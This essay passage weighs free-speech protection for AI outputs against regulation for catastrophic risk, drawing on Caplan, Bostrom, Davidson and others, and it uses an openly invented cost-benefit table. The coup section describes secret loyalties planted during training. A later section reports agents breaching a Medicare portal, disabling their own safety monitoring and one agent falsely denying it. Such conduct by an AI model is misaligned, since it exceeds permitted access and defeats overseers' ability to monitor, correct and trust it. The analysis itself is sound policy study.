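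A more serious danger is that governments can claim to act on readers' behalf. *Red Lion*, the 1969 case that allowed the government to require balanced broadcasting, put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. A state attorney general could use the same language to demand that a chatbot be fair to the president. Barthold says that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened television networks over late-night comedy and war reporting, using powers that survive because of *Red Lion*. Readers' rights protect people from the state only if they bar the government from interfering with the answers people receive, and they become dangerous if they require it to supply the right mix of answers. Editorial control remains the better defence against government demands for balance.

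Antitrust law can also give officials leverage over companies. Barthold argues that the Trump administration used Paramount's need for merger approval to pressure CBS News, which Paramount owned. This is probably the best support for the claim that companies that need official goodwill are easier to control, though the leverage came from a merger, and Wren would not have had one for officials to approve. Officials would have less to bargain with if merger rules were based on published measures of market share and a court could quickly review their decisions.

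Protecting editorial control doesn't have to invalidate every rule about market structure. In the 1990s cable companies challenged a federal law that made them carry local television stations. The Supreme Court agreed that choosing channels was protected editorial activity, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law in 1997 because Congress wanted to keep local stations in business and had not favoured any opinion. A rule that made a dominant AI company offer rival models alongside its own might survive on similar grounds, but one that dictated what the company's own model said about elections would be much harder to defend.

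## Weighing state control against catastrophe

The gravest fear behind the civil-liberties case is of state control that nobody could undo. By contrast, Congress can repeal a law that favours large companies, and the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions on editorial control. If the fear of permanent control is reasonable, both state control and its absence could lead to catastrophe, so it isn't enough to say that preventing mass death matters more than protecting chatbots.

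### How control could become permanent

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked why the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and Maoist China the weak point was succession, because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan does not think the dictatorships fell because they worked badly. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and both ruled until they died.

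1. A totalitarian regime lasts as long as its leaders stay committed to it.
2. Future leaders lose that commitment when they see that freer countries are richer and happier.
3. A regime can cut itself off from those countries, but then it stops learning from them and falls behind.
4. It would escape this dilemma if no free countries were left, or if technology let it keep sceptics out of its leadership.

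Caplan had in mind brain scans, genetic tests, psychiatric drugs that make people docile, and ways of extending a dictator's life. He gives surveillance little weight, since the later Soviet leaders kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. AI hardly appears in the chapter, but it could plausibly serve the same purposes. Software that reads officials' messages might pick out the doubters, and a state-controlled model might give rising officials a false picture of life abroad. The false picture seems less useful, because Soviet elites often saw the West for themselves, and a slanted chatbot wouldn't stop a minister from seeing the shops on a visit to Paris.

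Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5%. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't shrink, and rises to 25% if it shrinks to one. These are guesses, as he admits, but they show that he is worried mainly about political unification. An American agency that licensed AI models would leave the number of countries where it was. A world authority over AI would be more dangerous on his account, and he warns that exaggerated fear of other disasters could become the excuse for creating one. (In a blog post, Caplan (2008) added that he had never lost a night's sleep over this.)

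He also suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours refers readers to *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster route in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse. That check weakens as armies and ministries hand their work to AI systems. A leader might then make the systems obey him personally, either openly or through a secret loyalty instilled during training that ordinary testing misses. Or a few people might get sole use of the best models for hacking, strategy and weapons design before anyone else had comparable ones. After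 taking power, the group would need far less public cooperation to keep it.

The people who might seize power in this account include company executives as well as heads of state and generals, so it doesn't support leaving developers alone. Davidson and colleagues want audits for secret loyalties, models that refuse to help with a coup, and more than one institution with access to the strongest systems. But a government with power over training could plant a secret loyalty itself, and a single state-run AI project would give a handful of people the exclusive access they describe. A government also discourages developers from building models that would refuse to help with a coup if it won't buy models with refusals of their own, as the Pentagon wouldn't in its dispute with Anthropic.

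Jay Stanley's *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (ACLU, 2025) starts from George Orwell's remark that tanks suit despots because they are costly and complex, while muskets are "inherently democratic". ChatGPT looked to Stanley like a tank when it appeared in 2022. If only a few firms can afford to build the models that everyone uses, those firms can filter what people learn. A state would need to pressure only those few to influence what they filter, and big companies have often accommodated authoritarian governments.

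By August 2025 Stanley thought the outcome much less certain. More developers could build good models, and some models had become small enough to do useful work on a personal computer, where users can get answers without going through a company or official. He suggests watching how much training costs, whether people can run the models they want on their own machines, and whether open-source models stay healthy. A law that restricted open-weight models would push all of these towards centralized control.

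### When everyone has a musket

A weapon that anyone can own is reassuring only if it can't destroy a city. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2019) "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that some future invention will probably devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at preventing its use. He asks readers to imagine that people could make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

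Most ordinary remedies fail in this case. Threats don't deter people who are willing to die. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the remaining half could still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe. Censorship is "at best a stopgap", since someone else can rediscover the secret. Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need policing good enough to stop almost every attempt in advance and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

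He describes how the policing might work. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software scans the feed for suspicious activity, and officers step in when it finds some. He calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, supplying the whole world would take less than 1% of its income.

Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because nobody would be free to try anything else. Even a system built in advance and kept switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Its designers could require several independent bodies to approve its use, but he doesn't claim that this would work in practice. He also declines to say whether such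 powers would be desirable overall.

The hypothesis is conditional, and it doesn't establish that AI will produce an invention like the easy bomb. Bostrom says it favours the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. That covers someone growing a pandemic virus, but not a chatbot giving an opinion on immigration. The same system might still be used against speech, because officials could see everything people type, including what they ask a chatbot, and only the rules and the officials' own restraint would keep them from acting on it.

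Bostrom thinks some dangers would require global governance, while Caplan considers it the most dangerous political development of all. They disagree much less about rules that a single country makes for its own AI companies.

### Two possibilities, or three

Barthold doesn't think courts should give scenarios like these much weight. He argues that AI, as a medium of expression, is probably either an ordinary technology that makes people better informed and more articulate or an extraordinary source of ideas. If it is an ordinary technology, the law should treat it like every medium before it. If it is an extraordinary source of ideas, Americans should respond as they eventually did to Marxism, by letting people hear the ideas and judge for themselves. He thinks the First Amendment should protect AI outputs in both cases.

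Barthold acknowledges a third possibility in a footnote, that AI becomes superhuman and wants to manipulate or harm us. He calls this so speculative that it is hard to know what to do with it, and compares acting on it to stripping newspapers of their rights because a Bond villain might secretly take control of them all. He adds that if it did happen, a more powerful government would only give the hostile machine a better "leverage point".

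Barthold's first two possibilities make a good case against government control of opinions. But they don't cover a danger that many catastrophic-risk rules are meant to address, which is someone using an obedient, fairly ordinary model to make a weapon. A recipe for a pathogen is hardly an idea to debate. Barthold can fairly set weapons aside because he is writing about AI as a medium of expression, but this leaves his argument of little use to a legislature considering whether to test models for weapons knowledge.

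The point about leverage is partly right. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* observed that people who seized power with AI would have to trust it, and could not easily use humans to keep it in check. They would therefore make it much easier for a misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, to take power. This is a good reason to keep governments from ruling through AI, but a weaker reason to deny an agency the power to stop a training run, because a machine that captured such an agency would gain little beyond the ability to block its rivals.

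Events since Barthold published his paper in March 2026 have made the third possibility somewhat less far-fetched. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

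On October 20 OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These cases establish that AI agents sometimes gain access they shouldn't have, and sometimes interfere with the tools meant to catch them, without anyone asking them to. They also show that a government can wait months to hear about it. Nobody died in any of these cases, and none shows an AI trying to take power. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because they include only the cases OpenAI found and chose to publish, out of an unknown number of tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026)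 reports that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users, but that count doesn't measure how badly any of them were affected.

The Medicare breach is awkward for Barthold's argument because no newspaper has ever broken into a health department's computers. But the breach was an act, and a law against it would raise few of the problems that a law about chatbots' opinions does. The incidents therefore strengthen the case for controls on what agents do and for prompt reporting, but give almost no support to a rule about what chatbots may say.

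In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is evidence that many people close to the technology take the danger seriously, and it is hard to dismiss them all as simply wanting a bigger government. But the signatories chose themselves, and working at an AI company doesn't make someone good at predicting catastrophes. They also asked only for the means to slow down, a much smaller request than having officials approve models. Caplan would presumably still worry that the effort is international.

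### Defences that do not depend on scarcity

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, preparing for them may be better than trying to keep them rare. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They favor resilience, which means building society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They call the alternative, limiting who can get powerful AI, nonproliferation.

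Resilience against a biological attack would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as a chatbot's advice. Resilience against hackers would mean helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems before hackers do. Automated security tools are a good precedent. They have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and their makers gave them away. Defenders used them to great effect, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

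Nonproliferation looks brittle by comparison. If one model leaks, or training becomes much cheaper, the protection disappears, and a society that relied on it will have few other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan add in a newer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that enforcement would have to keep tightening. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to keep capable models scarce would have to restrict open-weight models too, then access to capable models over the internet, and eventually what researchers may publish. They ask anyone who favours such measures to say where they would stop.

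They offer three useful criteria for judging how extraordinary an intervention is: whether it acts on anticipated harms, whether it restricts people who are not themselves doing the harm, and whether it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An emergency order blocking a model would meet all three, while a blocking power that Congress had enacted, with a right of appeal, would meet only the first two.

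The history they cite is less alarming than the slippery slope they warn of, though. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have banned any bomb-making information from the internet, but the version that passed required the offender to have knowingly aided a crime. The government also tried to restrict encryption software, but largely gave up after court rulings and a change in its own policy. Both retreats are evidence that courts and open argument work as safeguards, and some evidence against the idea that one restriction inevitably leads to the next.

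Mark and Scher reply that some disasters leave no time to adapt. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and waiting for a disaster was tolerable because most flights still landed safely. They write that "resilience may prove impossible" against a misaligned system more intelligent than people. Bostrom similarly argues that only hours might pass between someone publishing a dangerous discovery and someone using it.

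This reply works well against plans to recover after an attack, but less well against DNA screening, which stops an attack before it starts. It also applies to both resilience and restriction, because both take time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition won't be smooth by default, that restricting access may help in the short run, and that the American government has so far done little to build resilience. They had earlier acknowledged that some of their favoured policies, such as open model releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The two approaches are therefore more compatible than the argument between them suggests, since a few months' delay from restricting access is worth much more to a hospital that uses the time to fix its computers.

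That preparation also matters for less severe damage, because no licensing system would catch every disruptive AI incident. Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), expects that such incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

### The comparison in numbers

A simple calculation can show where people disagree about a rule. The harm the rule prevents is the fall in the probability of catastrophe times the loss a catastrophe would cause. The harm it adds is the probability that officials will abuse it times the loss from that abuse. The figures below are invented, cover ten years, and measure loss in arbitrary units.

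| Invented figures | Disclosure rule | Power to block models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the rule | 0.95% | 0.7% |
| Loss from a catastrophe | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Harm prevented** | **0.5** | **3** |
| Chance that officials abuse the rule | 2% | 5% |
| Loss from the abuse | 5 | 40 |
| **Harm added** | **0.1** | **2** |
| Net benefit | 0.4 | 1 |

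Both rules are worth having, but the result for disclosure is much more robust. It would hold even if officials were twice as likely to abuse the rule, because demanding paperwork can do only limited damage. The rule's value depends on whether publishing a safety plan makes a developer any safer. If the rule cut the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.01 percentage points, it would no longer be worth even its small risk of harassment.

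The result for the blocking power can easily reverse. If the chance of abuse is 10% instead of 5%, the harm added is 4 and the power does more harm than good. The result is even more sensitive to the possibility that abuse becomes permanent. Suppose one case of abuse in 20 turns into the kind of lasting control Caplan describes, with a loss of 1,000, the same as a catastrophe. The average loss from abuse then rises from 40 to 88. Even with a 5% chance of abuse, the harm added rises to 4.4, and the power again does more harm than good. The power breaks even if about one case in 48 becomes permanent. Nobody can estimate the actual proportion well enough to know whether it is above or below that level.

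The result also depends heavily on the initial chance of catastrophe. Suppose the blocking power always removes three-tenths of the risk. If the initial chance is 10%, the power prevents 30 units of harm, which outweighs every version of the abuse figure above. A reader of Barthold's footnote might start from 0.01% instead, in which case the power prevents only 0.03 units and that reader will reject it at once. The same reader should also reject the disclosure rule, though adopting it would make very little difference.

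Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this exercise because they think estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation. There are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from, they argue, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They also think a state owes people a justification they can reasonably accept before it restricts them, which the table leaves out. Both objections are fair. The table is no guide to what Congress should do, but it explains how intelligent people can disagree over whether the same blocking power is obviously necessary or reckless. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that do little harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, which favours disclosure.

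The table leaves out the ordinary losses from delaying useful models. It also leaves out abuse by companies, which an outside check might reduce. If Davidson and colleagues are right about secret loyalties, it would also be risky for an agency never to inspect a developer's internal operations.

### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards can increase the net benefit of a blocking power even if they let some dangerous models through. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they cut the chance of abuse from 5% to 2% and reduce the harm prevented from 3 to 2.5. The net benefit then rises from 1 to 1.7. If one case of abuse in 20 becomes permanent, the safeguards turn a net loss of 1.4 into a net gain of about 0.7.

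A statute could list the dangers an agency may consider and forbid it to consider the opinions a model expresses or its maker's politics. This ban would have almost no effect on the safety benefits of testing for pathogen and hacking risks, because politics is irrelevant to those tests. It could hinder an audit for secret loyalties, since testers may need to check whether a model treats one politician's orders differently from another's. The law could allow that test by distinguishing whom a model obeys from the opinions it expresses about them. A model built to incite political violence would be harder to address, because the agency would probably have to leave it to incitement law, which mostly applies after the incitement has occurred.

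Independent evaluators make it harder for one official to invent a danger. A law could also require two separate bodies to agree before the government blocks a model, along the lines of Bostrom's shared permission. If each body identifies 90% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, both will identify only 81%, so the share that gets through rises from 10% to 19%. A law that let either body block a model would catch 99%, but it would also give a vindictive government two chances to find a willing evaluator. Each extra evaluator also adds another place from which a dangerous model or a weapons recipe might leak.

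Quick court review limits how long an agency can hold up a critic's model on a pretext. But the judge has little time to assess technical evidence, some of it secret, and may get it wrong. If the judge wrongly allows the release of a model that runs on the company's own servers, the government can come back with better evidence, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. A sensible compromise would keep the block in place for a short fixed period while the court decides, and lift it if the government misses its deadline. An honest developer's release would then reach readers a few weeks late.

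Expiry dates deal most directly with the danger of permanence, because the power ends unless Congress votes to keep it. But Congress can keep renewing it. It put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, then repeatedly renewed the main ones until they lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates could also reduce safety, because deadlock in Congress might let the power lapse at a bad moment. Developers could delay a risky training run until the law ran out, and an agency that might soon close would struggle to hire good testers. Congress could reduce the damage by putting the expiry date on the blocking power alone and leaving testing and incident reports in force. Officials would then still find out about a dangerous model, even if they had to ask Congress for the power to stop it.
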